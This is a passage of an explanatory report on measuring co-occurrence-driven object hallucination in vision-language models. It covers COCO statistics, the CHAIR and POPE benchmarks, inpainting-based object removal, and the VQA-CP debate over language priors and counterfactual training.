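# Testing vision-language models for co-occurrence hallucination by adding and removing objects in images

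## Object hallucination, co-occurrence and how images are edited

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes an image and text and answers in text. Such models sometimes report an object that is absent from an image but usually appears in that kind of scene. Researchers test for this error by deleting, adding or swapping objects in photographs and then asking the model whether a particular object is there.

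An editor might erase the keyboard from a photograph of a desk with a monitor, a mouse and a keyboard, then fill the gap with bare desktop. If a model still answers yes to "Is there a keyboard in the image?", that answer alone does not show why. The monitor and mouse may have led to it, since the three objects usually appear together. The model may instead answer yes to most questions, or a faint outline of the keyboard may remain on the desk.

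### How an image reaches the language model

Most vision-language models start with a vision encoder, a neural network that cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, gives 256 lists. A projection layer then converts these lists into the form a language model uses for words. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA, an early open model in which this layer was a single matrix multiplication, H = W·Z. Z is the encoder's output, W is a matrix learned in training, and H is a sequence of "visual tokens", each as long as the list of numbers that represents a word.

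The language model processes the visual tokens and the words of the question together. Its output layer gives every word or word fragment in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The answer to the keyboard question depends on whether "yes" gets a higher probability than "no". The image and the wording of the question both affect these probabilities, so either or both can lead the model to answer "yes".

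In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), Brown, Hoang and colleagues use the term "fusion boundary" for the first layer in which image and text can interact. In LLaVA, that is the start of the language model. *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes two alternatives to plain projection: a set of learned queries that extract a compressed version of the image, and connections that mix image and text in many layers of the language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an open model family that combines approaches. A small network merges each two-by-two block of image features into one token, and features from several depths of the encoder also enter deeper layers of the language model. A few recent models have no separate encoder. When Brown and colleagues trained models with and without one using equal computing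 power, those without one did worse on questions about images.

The language model in a vision-language model can be much larger than the vision encoder. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) trains only a projector with 50 million parameters, which connects a vision encoder of 400 million to GLM-5.2, a language model of 743 billion. The language model therefore keeps whatever it learned from text about desks and keyboards when it processes an image.

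### Two kinds of error

An object hallucination is a report of an object that is not in the image. A miss is the opposite error, a denial that an object is there when it is. A yes-or-no question therefore has four possible outcomes. This table shows invented counts for a model that answers 100 questions about objects that are present and 100 about objects that are absent.

| | Model answers yes | Model answers no |
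|---|---|---|
| Object present | 90 (correct) | 10 (misses) |
| Object absent | 30 (object hallucinations) | 70 (correct) |

Four standard measures come from these counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct: 160 of 200, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of yes answers that are correct: 90 of 120, or 75%.
- Recall is the share of present objects that the model reports: 90 of 100, or 90%.
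- The false-yes rate is the share of absent objects that the model reports: 30 of 100, or 30%.

None of these measures is reliable on its own. A model that always answered yes would have perfect recall but a false-yes rate of 100%. If a test used only photographs from which an editor had removed the object in question, a model that always answered no would get every answer right.

### Co-occurrence

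Co-occurrence is how often two objects, or an object and a type of scene, appear together in a set of images. In another invented example, someone counts monitors and keyboards in 1,000 photographs.

| | Keyboard | No keyboard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No monitor | 90 | 710 | 800 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Keyboards appear in 250 of the 1,000 photographs, a base rate of 25%. They appear in 160 of the 200 photographs with a monitor, or 80%. A keyboard is therefore 3.2 times as common in photographs with a monitor as it is overall (80% / 25%). A ratio of 1 would mean that knowing a photograph has a monitor doesn't help predict whether it has a keyboard.

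A program that cannot detect keyboards could instead answer yes whenever it finds a monitor. It would be right on 870 of these 1,000 photographs, compared with 750 for always answering no. The shortcut works because most of the photographs contain either both objects or neither. It fails on all 40 photographs of a monitor without a keyboard and all 90 of a keyboard without a monitor. Erasing the keyboard from the desk produces another picture of a monitor without a keyboard. The program would score zero on a test made up entirely of such pictures, despite being 87% accurate on the full set.

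No real model is this crude, and context is often good evidence. A grey strip half hidden behind a coffee cup is probably a keyboard if it lies in front of a monitor. Context becomes a problem when a model gives it more weight than what is plainly visible.

### COCO and its keyboards

Real counts are available for COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes that Lin, Maire and colleagues presented in *Microsoft COCO* (2014). They chose 91 types of object, and the 2014 release has hand-drawn outlines for 80 of them, including the keyboard and the computer mouse. The desk is not among the 80 because of confusion with the dining table.

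Eight paid workers checked each image for the types of object in it. Others then marked and outlined every instance. Lin and colleagues estimate that this process caught over 99% of the object types present, which matters for hallucination tests because an image whose labels list no keyboard should not contain one. The researchers also found that even experts often disagreed about whether an object was there.

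Co-occurrence in COCO partly reflects what its makers searched for. To avoid neat pictures of single objects, Lin and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for pairs, such as "dog + car". The average COCO image has 3.5 types of object, and only 10% of images have just one type, compared with over 60% in the older collections ImageNet and PASCAL VOC. These co-occurrences also enter models' training data, since Liu and colleagues built LLaVA's 158,000 training conversations and descriptions from COCO images.

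Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, counted pairs of objects in COCO's 82,783 training images. A keyboard appears with a mouse in 860 images and without one in 601. Fewer than 2% of the images therefore have a keyboard, and 59% of those also have a mouse. The imbalance is much greater for skis, which appear with a person in 2,180 images and without one in 29.

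Kim and colleagues repeated an experiment from *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020), which trained an image classifier on these photographs. The classifier outputs a probability for each type of object and no text, so its errors can't come from a language model. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when images with the object get higher probabilities than images without it. Average precision for keyboards was 85.0 when a mouse was in view and 44.6 when none was. Across the 20 classes that depended most on context, it averaged 66.2 when the class that usually appears alongside was present and 24.5 when it was absent. Kim and colleagues rebuilt the classifier from scratch and got 65.0 and 23.9.

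Some of that gap arises because average precision tends to fall as images with the object get rarer, and both test sets use the same images without the object. For skis, 984 test images showed them with a person and 9 without, compared with 39,511 images without skis. Keyboards are better balanced, at 467 and 278, so their gap is harder to explain this way.

Context also helped the model recognize objects. When Singh and colleagues gave ten times the weight in training to objects without their usual companions, the score on such images rose from 24.5 to 30.4, but the score on ordinary images fell from 66.2 to 60.8.

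Singh and colleagues warned that a classifier might fail to recognise a microwave outdoors, or might report a refrigerator in a kitchen that has only a microwave. Their scores concern objects that are in the picture, so they mostly reflect the first kind of error. The scores also compare different photographs. For example, skateboards without riders appear from more varied angles than skateboards with riders, so the missing rider is not the only difference.

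### Counting invented objects in captions

The second error already had a measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. CHAIR checks the objects in a model's caption against the objects in the image. A program picks out the nouns and uses a list of synonyms to match them to the 80 COCO classes, so "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if it appears in either COCO's outlines or the captions people wrote for the same image. Both sources are necessary because people write "table" for a coffee table, which COCO does not label as a dining table, and often leave out things that the outlines include.

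CHAIR has two versions. CHAIRi is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and CHAIRs is the share of captions that mention at least one such object. One captioning model described a photograph as a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. One of the three mentioned objects is wrong, so CHAIRi for this caption is 0.33, and CHAIRs is 1.

The models of 2018 invented an object in between 7.4% and 17.7% of their captions, most often a dining table. The invented objects tended to suit the scene, such as laptops in captions of photographs with cats and chairs in captions of photographs with dogs. Rohrbach and colleagues also tried a split of COCO in which the pairs of objects in the test captions had not appeared together in the training captions. For a captioner named TopDown, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to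 11.3%. This rise would be expected if captioners rely on familiar combinations, though here too the photographs differ.

Researchers still use CHAIR. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to the long descriptions that models write when asked to describe an image in detail. A model can score well by mentioning very little, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) adds recall, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions. CHAIR also tests only the objects that the model happens to mention. If the caption of the desk never mentions a keyboard, we can't tell how the model would have answered a question about one. Polling questions, the yes-or-no format that the benchmark POPE uses, let the tester choose the object.

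Even then, an unedited photograph cannot show whether the cat influenced the model's answer about the laptop. To test that, someone has to remove the cat and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

### Erasing the keyboard

A counterfactual image is an image changed in one chosen respect. The first step in making one by removing an object is to locate the object. COCO includes hand-drawn outlines of objects, and a segmentation program can draw outlines for other photographs. The outline becomes a mask, a second image of the same size with a 1 at every pixel to replace and a 0 everywhere else.

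Next, the editor widens the mask by a few pixels. Outlines are rarely exact, and a leftover sliver of the object can make the filling program redraw the whole object, as Wasserman, Rotstein and colleagues (2024) note in *Paint by Inpaint*. The wider mask still misses shadows and reflections well outside the outline. *OSOR* (2026) trains a removal model to erase those too.

The last step is inpainting, which fills the masked region with generated content that fits its surroundings. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Stable Inpainting*, write the result as (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ G, where x is the photograph, M the mask, G the generated image and ⊙ pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The generated pixels replace the photograph only inside the mask. G now usually comes from a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains.

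When used to remove an object, diffusion models often put a new one in its place. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025) calls this mask hallucination. Wang and colleagues trace it partly to training, in which the model receives photographs with random regions hidden, along with a caption for the whole image. It learns to restore hidden objects even when the caption does not mention them. Shadows, similar objects nearby and the shape of the mask can then hint at what to fill in. The model's output may also depend more on the patterns it learned from photographs than on its instructions. A keyboard-shaped hole between a monitor and a mouse is close to a worst case, because the co-occurrence that might mislead the vision-language model also influences the editing tool.

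In *CLIPAway*, Ekin, Yildirim and colleagues (2024) show a person erased from a surfboard being replaced by another person, and a plane erased from an airfield being replaced by another plane. They also measured how often removal worked on COCO images, using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. A removal counted as a success if CLIP's best label for the region changed. The inpainting version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 76% to 81% for three older inpainting programs that don't use diffusion. Two other diffusion methods reached about 85%, so the weakness varies among diffusion methods. The measure is generous, because it counts a keyboard that turns into a book as a success.

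For a hallucination test, a removal that leaves the object in the image is worse than one that merely looks bad. If the inpainting model replaces a keyboard with a new keyboard, a vision-language model that correctly reports a keyboard will be marked as hallucinating. Telling the inpainting model what to draw may not prevent this, since Ekin and colleagues found that the prompt "background" made no difference.

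Wasserman and colleagues needed clean removals to train an editing model. They prompted the inpainting model for an empty place and named the erased object as something to avoid. To check the results, they generated three fills for each hole and compared them using CLIP. Fills that show only background tend to look alike, so large differences among the three suggested that some contained objects. They also rejected any fill that CLIP matched too closely to the name of the erased object. They set the thresholds for both checks using 500 filled images that they had sorted by hand into successes and failures.

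## Language priors and counterfactual samples in visual question answering

Several years before LLaVA, researchers were already asking the same question about two versions of a picture. They worked on visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a written question about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the task in its open-ended form and released about 250,000 images with 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. A typical VQA model of that period turned the image and the question into lists of numbers, combined them, and picked an answer from a fixed list of the 1,000 to 3,000 most common answers, rather than writing sentences.

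### Answers that need no picture

A language prior is a tendency to give the answer that the words of the question make likely, whatever the image shows. This tendency raised scores on the first VQA dataset. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the dataset's questions that start with "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that start with "How many". For questions that start with "Do you see a", a program that always answers "yes" scores 87% without using the rest of the question or the image.

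"Do you see a keyboard?" is the kind of polling question that the POPE benchmark later used. The dataset's answers are lopsided because workers wrote the questions while looking at the image, and people seldom ask about a clock tower unless they can see one. The answer is yes for 98% of the questions that start with "Is there a clock".

A model with a plain yes-bias would do just as well on these questions. When the wording makes "no" likely, however, a language prior would lead a model to answer no, while a yes-bias would lead it to answer yes. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues found in *Yin and Yang* (2015) that, for the clip-art scenes in the VQA dataset, questions starting with "are there leaves on" nearly always have the answer no. People tend to ask about leaves when a tree has none.

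Zhang and colleagues also measured how well a model could answer the yes-or-no questions about clip art without the images. Always answering yes scored 68.67%. Looking up the most common answer for the first four words scored 75.11%, and a neural network that received the whole question scored 78.90%. A comparable network that also received a description of the scene did no better, scoring 78.49%.

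### Editing clip art until the answer flips

To remove this advantage, Zhang and colleagues gave workers a clip-art scene and a yes-or-no question about it, and asked them to alter the scene until the answer flipped. The workers had to change as little as possible, trying facial expressions and poses first, then moving things, and only then adding or deleting them. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. The question also had to make sense for the altered scene. For "Is the woman sitting on a couch?", a worker could make the woman stand up but not delete her.

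Editors could not flip the answers to some questions. The clip-art library had no rain, for example, so the answer to "Is it raining?" was always no. Such cases made up about 6% of the test set. For about another 15%, the most common answer among ten new workers did not match the answer the editor had intended.

The network without an image fell from 78.90% on the original test to 65.98% on the balanced one, and the network with an image fell from 78.49% to 65.89%. Always answering "no" would have scored 63.85% on the balanced test, which is above 50% because the scoring gives partial credit when the people who supplied the answers disagree.

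Because the original and edited scenes have opposite answers, they could also be scored as a pair, with a model succeeding only if it answers correctly for both. Any model that ignores the image gives the same answer twice and scores zero. The network that received the image got 3.20% of pairs right, although it had scored 65.89% on single scenes. Tossing a coin for each scene would get 25%, so the network must usually have repeated its answer.

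Training on edited pairs raised its paired score to 23.13%. Zhang and colleagues designed a network to examine the objects named in the question, and its score rose from 9.84% to 34.73%. BEAF and ROHE, two later hallucination tests for vision-language models, again pair one question with two images.

### Finding a second photograph

In 2016 Goyal and colleagues considered such fine edits impossible in real photographs, so they searched for suitable existing photographs instead. For each image in the VQA dataset, they used an image classifier's features to find the 24 most similar images in the collection. Workers saw the question, its original answer and the 24 candidates, and picked an image for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image.

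The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs. It is not perfectly balanced. Workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions, sometimes because the object was small and the similar images lacked it, and sometimes because the alternative was rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the most common new answer was the same as the old one.

Models trained on the original dataset did worse on the balanced one. MCB, the model that won the 2016 VQA competition, fell from 60.36% to 54.22% accuracy. It fell from 81.20% to 70.40% on yes-or-no questions, but lost only about three points on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number. A model without access to the image fell from 48.21% to 41.40%.

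Goyal and colleagues also used paired scoring to test HieCoAtt, a model that weighs parts of the image and the question by relevance. It answered correctly for both images in 13.5% of pairs and gave identical answers in 59.9%. After training on the balanced data, it got 17.7% of pairs right and gave identical answers in 49.4%.

Comparing two similar photographs is less controlled than comparing a scene with an edited copy. As with the COCO classifier's scores, the photographs differ in more than one detail, so a changed answer could have many causes. A repeated answer is easier to interpret, since it means the model did not respond to a difference that should have changed its answer.

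### Giving the test different answers

VQA v2 weakened the language prior, but its training and test questions still had similar answers, so a model that memorized the likely answer to each kind of question kept some of its advantage. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) removed that advantage by dividing the same data differently. They merged the training and validation questions and grouped them by their first few words and their answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are white, but not if one is white and the other is black.

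The procedure then assigned each whole group to either the training set or the test set, while making sure that nearly all the words in the test questions appeared somewhere in training. The resulting dataset, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), has a version for each VQA dataset. In the first version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

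This table compares models trained and tested on VQA v2 with the same models trained and tested on VQA-CP v2.

| Model | VQA v2, all | VQA-CP v2, all | VQA v2, yes/no | VQA-CP v2, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.01% | 15.95% | 67.95% | 35.09% |
| Question and whole-image features | 51.61% | 19.73% | 73.06% | 34.25% |
| Neural Module Networks | 51.62% | 27.47% | 73.38% | 38.94% |
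| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.02% | 24.96% | 68.89% | 38.35% |
| MCB | 59.71% | 36.33% | 77.91% | 41.01% |

All five models did worse than guessing on the yes-or-no questions of VQA-CP v2 because they gave the answer that was most common in training, which was usually wrong in the test. A model that only failed to detect the object would be right about half the time.

To build VQA-CP, Agrawal and colleagues deliberately left the images unchanged and varied only which answers went with which question wording. The benchmark therefore tests for a prior that depends on the start of the question. Objects that usually appear together, such as monitors and keyboards, still do so in both the training and test sets.

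### Masking the tie

The next step was to generate altered examples automatically and train on them. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, built on a widely used VQA model called UpDn. An object detector first finds regions of the image that probably contain objects, and UpDn represents each region by a list of numbers. The procedure hides an object by deleting its list, without editing any pixels.

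For each training example, the model first learns from the original image, question and answer. The procedure then makes an altered copy by masking either objects in the image or words in the question, with equal probability. When it masks objects, it goes through these steps:

1. It extracts the nouns from the question and answer, and keeps the detected objects whose names are closest to them in meaning.
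2. It scores how much each of these objects contributes to the right answer. The score is s(a, v) = Σₖ ∂P(a)/∂vₖ, where P(a) is the probability that the model gives to the right answer a, and the vₖ are the numbers representing object v. A high score means that a small increase in those numbers would raise the probability of the right answer.
3. It ranks the objects by score and selects the smallest set from the top whose exp(s) values add up to more than 65% of the total for all the candidates. These are the critical objects.
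4. It shows the model only the critical objects, along with the question. Any right answer that is among the model's top guesses is struck off the list of right answers for the altered copy.
5. It trains the model on the image without the critical objects, using whatever right answers remain.

One example from Chen and colleagues is a photograph of a man in a green tie, with the question "What color is the man's tie?" Suppose the candidates are the tie, the shirt and the man, with these invented scores.

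| Object | Score s | exp(s) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 2.0 | 7.39 | 71% |
| Shirt | 0.5 | 1.65 | 16% |
| Man | 0.3 | 1.35 | 13% |

The tie alone exceeds 65%, so it is the only critical object. If the model answers "green" when given just the tie, the procedure removes "green" from the right answers. No right answer is left, so the training target for the image without the tie is zero for every answer on the list. This trains the model not to be confident of "green" when the tie is missing. If the model doesn't answer "green" from the tie alone, "green" remains a right answer, because the tie might not be what mattered.

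Masking words works the same way. The procedure keeps the opening "what color" and blanks out the remaining word that contributes most to the answer. A model that still answers "green" to "What color is the man's ___?" is relying on something other than the word "tie".

The altered copy provides less information than an edited photograph would. For an image of a keyboard and the question "Is there a keyboard in the image?", the procedure masks the keyboard and removes "yes" as an answer, but does not replace it with "no". The masking may also be incomplete, because detected regions overlap and a neighbouring region can include half the keyboard. In a later version of the method, Chen and colleagues also masked any region that overlapped a critical object by 60% or more.

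Chen and colleagues got their best result by adding the procedure to the LMH model. During training, LMH combines the answers of an ordinary VQA model with those of a second model that receives only the question. The ordinary model then learns mostly from examples whose answers are hard to predict from the question alone, and it is used alone at test time. The procedure raised LMH's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 52.45% to 58.95%, a record at the time. Masking only objects gave 58.23%, and masking only words gave 56.66%.

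The procedure improved accuracy much less without the question-only model, raising UpDn's from 39.68% to 41.16%. On VQA v2, where the usual answers are still often correct, it lowered LMH's accuracy from 61.64% to 59.91%.

### Did the gains come from looking?

Two critiques appeared within months. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined HINT and SCR, two earlier methods that train a model to base its answers on the parts of an image that people consider important. Both had raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by 8 to 10 points. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with inverted importance scores, so that the model learned to rely on the parts people had ignored, and again with random scores.

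| Guidance during training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that people considered important | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Parts that people ignored | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random parts, chosen once | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random parts, redrawn in every round of training | 48.1% | 49.2% |

UpDn scored 40.1% without any guidance. The wrong guidance worked as well as the right guidance, and the researchers found no statistically significant differences among the versions. They then dropped the guidance and trained the model, on a fixed 1% of the data, to give every answer a score of zero. The model trained this way reached 48.9%.

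Their explanation is that all these methods disrupt what the model has memorized. UpDn's accuracy on its training questions was 84.0%, compared with 73.9% for HINT and 75.9% for SCR. Forgetting the usual answers improves accuracy on VQA-CP, where those answers are mostly wrong, but lowers it on VQA v2, where they are mostly right. A model that had learned to use the image should have done well on both.

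Shrestha and colleagues did not test the masking procedure, but the same suspicion applies to it because its altered copies also train the model's scores towards zero for every answer. Hiding the tie may therefore help no more than hiding some other object.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) criticised VQA-CP itself in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. The group included everyone who wrote the HINT and SCR study. They pointed out that the sorting makes the distribution of test answers roughly the inverse of the training distribution, which a method can exploit without using the images any better. To demonstrate this, they wrote a program that counts the training answers for each of 65 question openings and then guesses at random, favouring the answers that were rare. If "Is there a" had 90 yes answers and 10 no answers in training, the program would answer no 90% of the time.

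This table sets that program beside LMH with and without the masking procedure, all on VQA-CP v2.

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMH | 69.81% | 44.46% | 45.54% | 52.45% |
| LMH with masking | 84.37% | 49.42% | 48.21% | 58.95% |
| Inverted random guessing | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% | 31.81% |
| UpDn trained with random images | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% | 55.37% |

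On yes-or-no and number questions, a program without access to the images scores within about a point of the masking procedure, so high scores on these questions are not evidence that a model interprets images better. The procedure gained 2.67 points on the "other" questions, which are more informative because they have too many possible answers for guessing to work.

The last row shows another experiment by Teney and colleagues, who paired each training question with a random image from other questions and trained UpDn to lower its score for the original answer. This is a crude alternative to masking, since the image no longer supports the answer but nobody has to identify the critical object. It scored nearly as high as masking on yes-or-no questions and four points lower on the others.

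Teney and colleagues also objected to how researchers ran the test. VQA-CP has no separate set for choosing a model's settings, so many researchers used the test set, and Chen and colleagues also compared their settings on it. To check that a method did no harm, researchers usually retrained the model on VQA v2, which produces a different model. Teney and colleagues instead held back 8,000 of the VQA-CP training questions and tested the same model on those questions and on the test set. Training with random images raised the test score from 38.82% to 55.37% but lowered the score on the held-back questions from 64.73% to 54.24%. The retrained model lost under three points on VQA v2, so the usual check would not have revealed most of this drop.

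They recommended testing one model on both kinds of data and focusing on the "other" questions. For future datasets, they suggested counterfactual examples, which test whether a model's answer changes when the relevant part of the input changes.

### Replies to the critics

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) followed some of Teney and colleagues' advice in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering*, an extended version of the masking paper. They reported the gap between VQA v2 and VQA-CP v2 on "other" questions, which was 9.50 points for LMH and 6.90 with the original masking procedure. They still retrained the model to get the VQA v2 figure.

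They also added a second test, GQA-OOD, which separates questions with common answers from questions with rare ones and scores the same model on both. On this test, the original procedure raised LMH's accuracy only slightly on rare answers, from 40.73% to 41.49%, and lowered it on common ones, from 45.93% to 44.09%. Plain UpDn scored higher than LMH with or without the procedure, reaching 42.90% on rare answers and 49.45% on common ones. The large gains on VQA-CP therefore did not carry over to a test built differently.

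The 2021 version of the method adds a training step that teaches the model to give different answers to an ordinary example and to altered or mismatched ones. This partly tests whether the choice of masked object matters. The extra step raised the model's score on VQA-CP v2 from 59.54% to 61.13% when it used examples with critical objects or words masked, and to 60.74% when it used random mismatches. Random mismatches therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement that masked examples gave. All these models had already trained on masked critical objects, so the comparison doesn't test how well random masking would work from the start.

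Results from 2021 weakened one piece of evidence that masking makes models look at the relevant objects. In 2020, Chen and colleagues measured how closely the objects that most influenced an answer matched the nouns in the question and answer. With masking, the score for the most influential object rose from 29.67 to 33.43. The test was partly circular, because the procedure uses the same kind of match to decide which objects it may mask. In the 2021 results, the original procedure lowered the corresponding score from 17.81 to 16.54, though the extended method raised it to 19.54.

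In a later reply, *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) defend directing a model to relevant objects. They argue that earlier studies trained and tested such methods on flawed data. The studies assumed that the image features contained what the question was about, but features from an object detector often don't. If the detector missed a tie that the question asked about, no guidance could lead the model to it. Reich and Schultz found that the methods can be much more effective when the features contain the relevant information.

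HINT, SCR and similar methods could therefore work under better conditions. But their old scores on VQA-CP are not evidence that their guidance helped, because the same models reached those scores with random guidance.

### Removing objects from photographs

In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) edited real photographs in bulk, which had seemed impossible in 2016. They used an inpainting program to remove objects from COCO images that appear in VQA v2. In one set of edits, they removed an object irrelevant to the question, so the answer should have stayed the same. In the other, they removed one of several objects that the question asked the model to count, so the answer should have dropped by one.

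To find irrelevant objects, they matched the words of each question and answer to COCO's 80 classes with a list of synonyms, as CHAIR does for captions. Any labelled class in the image that did not match was a candidate for removal. The program then removed every instance of that class if the largest covered less than 10% of the image and the class barely overlapped the objects in the question. They kept only questions on which all ten human answers agreed. Their test set contains 108,239 of these edits.

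They tested three models. CNN+LSTM combines a summary of the whole image with the question, SAAA weights some regions of the image more than others, and SNMN breaks the question into smaller tasks.

| | CNN+LSTM | SAAA | SNMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original photographs | 60.21% | 70.26% | 66.04% |
| Answer changed after an irrelevant removal | 17.89% | 7.85% | 6.52% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 7.44% | 3.47% | 2.85% |
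| Changed from wrong to right | 6.93% | 2.79% | 2.55% |
| Count did not drop by one after a relevant removal | 81.41% | 78.44% | 78.92% |

SAAA was the most accurate model but changed its answer more often than SNMN, so accuracy and stability did not go together.

Some of the changes in the models' answers may come from bad edits. Three people checked 4,960 edited examples in which at least one model had changed its answer. For 91%, all three agreed that the original answer still held. The size of the removed object made little difference to how often answers became wrong. CNN+LSTM went from right to wrong in about 7% of cases when the object covered under 1% of the image, and in 8.7% when it covered 9% to 10%. If damage to the picture were the main cause, the rate should have risen faster with object size.

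Agarwal and colleagues found changes from a wrong answer to the right one especially informative. They calculated that a random disturbance would produce such a change in only 0.013% of cases, because the model has 3,000 answers to choose from. That estimate is much too low for many questions. If a model answers a yes-or-no question incorrectly but scores the right answer almost as high, a slight blur in the image might be enough to switch its answer.

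The counting figures also need care because they include questions that the model got wrong before the edit. In 29% to 32% of cases, the count was right before the edit and wrong after it. Yet the overall rate is what one would expect from a strong language prior, because a model that answered "2" to every "How many" question would never lower its count by one.

Training on the edited images helped most with counting. Adding both kinds of edit to the training data reduced SAAA's failure rate from 77.74% to 52.71%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Adding edits only slightly reduced how often SAAA changed its answer after an irrelevant object was removed, from 7.53% to 7.09%.

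### Words or surroundings

The two kinds of edit reveal different faults. Both images in a pair come with the same question, so a model that repeats an answer that should have changed may be relying on the question's wording. When a model changes an answer that should have stayed the same, the cause must be something in the image, either the removed object or a trace of the editing.

The VQA researchers knew that objects in an image could mislead a model. Zhang and colleagues noted that giraffes in COCO usually stand in grass next to a tree, so a captioning model that recognizes only the giraffe can add the grass and tree and usually be right. But VQA v2 and VQA-CP were designed to counter expectations that come from the question, not from objects in the image, and that difference matters for hallucination tests.

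Suppose one model has learned to answer yes whenever a question starts with "Is there a", and another answers yes to questions about keyboards whenever it detects a monitor and a mouse. Neither can recognize a keyboard. This is how they would answer "Is there a keyboard in the image?".

| Photograph | Correct answer | Model that follows the words | Model that follows the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
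| Desk with monitor, mouse and keyboard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same desk, keyboard erased | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same desk, keyboard, monitor and mouse all erased | No | Yes | No |
| Keyboard lying alone on a lawn | Yes | Yes | No |

Both models wrongly answer yes after the keyboard is erased, so this edit alone does not distinguish them. Their answers differ only when the monitor and mouse are also removed, or when the keyboard appears somewhere unusual. Paired scoring on the first two photographs does not distinguish them either, because both models answer yes each time and score zero.

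Agarwal and colleagues show a real example of the third kind of photograph. Their models wrongly reported a cat in a picture with dogs, and correctly reported no cat after the program removed the dogs. The question was the same both times, so its wording cannot explain the difference. However, the researchers suspect that the models mistook the dogs for cats, which would be an error caused by resemblance rather than co-occurrence.

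Another of their examples fits co-occurrence better. The models failed to identify a kitchen when a bowl was in view, despite a microwave in the background, but identified it correctly after the bowl was removed. Agarwal and colleagues think the models had linked bowls with bathrooms. In a third picture, the models recognized partly hidden zebras next to giraffes but missed them after the giraffes were erased. The COCO classifier likewise did worse on keyboards when there was no mouse, but here the rest of the photograph stayed the same. These examples are hand-picked, and the overall rates of changed answers do not distinguish changes due to co-occurrence from those due to resemblance or a flawed edit.

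## Polling questions about absent objects

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), the most widely used test for object hallucination, asks about several objects in one photograph, some present and some absent, whereas VQA v2 pairs one question with two photographs. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) proposed POPE in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* because they found CHAIR, the measure based on captions, too unstable. When they asked LLaVA for "a short caption", 10.5% of the objects it mentioned were not in the image, compared with 18.8% when they asked for "a brief description", which produced captions about 40% longer.

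### The objects that models invented

Li, Du and colleagues first examined the captions that four models wrote for COCO images. They suspected that models invent objects that are common in their instruction data or that often appear alongside the objects in the image. Instruction data consists of example conversations and descriptions that teach a model to follow requests. Most of it came from COCO images at the time, so the researchers counted objects in COCO rather than in the instruction data itself.

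On average, 42% to 55% of the invented objects in an image were among COCO's ten most common, depending on the model. That share would be about 12.5% if models invented all 80 object types equally often. In images with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables.

These figures show that hallucination correlates with both object frequency and co-occurrence, but they don't separate the two. Chairs, for example, are common both in general and near tables. Models also correctly mention common objects more often, which gives them more chances to mention one wrongly.

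### Three ways to choose an absent object

POPE uses 500 images from COCO's validation set. Each image has six polling questions, three about objects in the image and three about absent ones. The correct answer is yes for half of the 3,000 questions, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

There are three versions of the test. They share the same images and the same questions about present objects, but choose the absent objects differently:

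- The random version picks any three objects that are not in the image.
- The popular version picks the three most common objects in the dataset that are not in the image.
- The adversarial version picks absent objects that most often appear with the objects in the image.

Suppose the desk photograph shows a monitor, a mouse and a cup, but no keyboard. This table extends the invented counts for 1,000 photographs from the start of the report.

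| Absent object | All photographs (1,000) | With a monitor (200) | With a mouse (180) | With a cup (300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 500 | 90 | 85 | 170 |
| Chair | 350 | 110 | 100 | 130 |
| Car | 300 | 10 | 8 | 50 |
| Keyboard | 250 | 160 | 150 | 60 |

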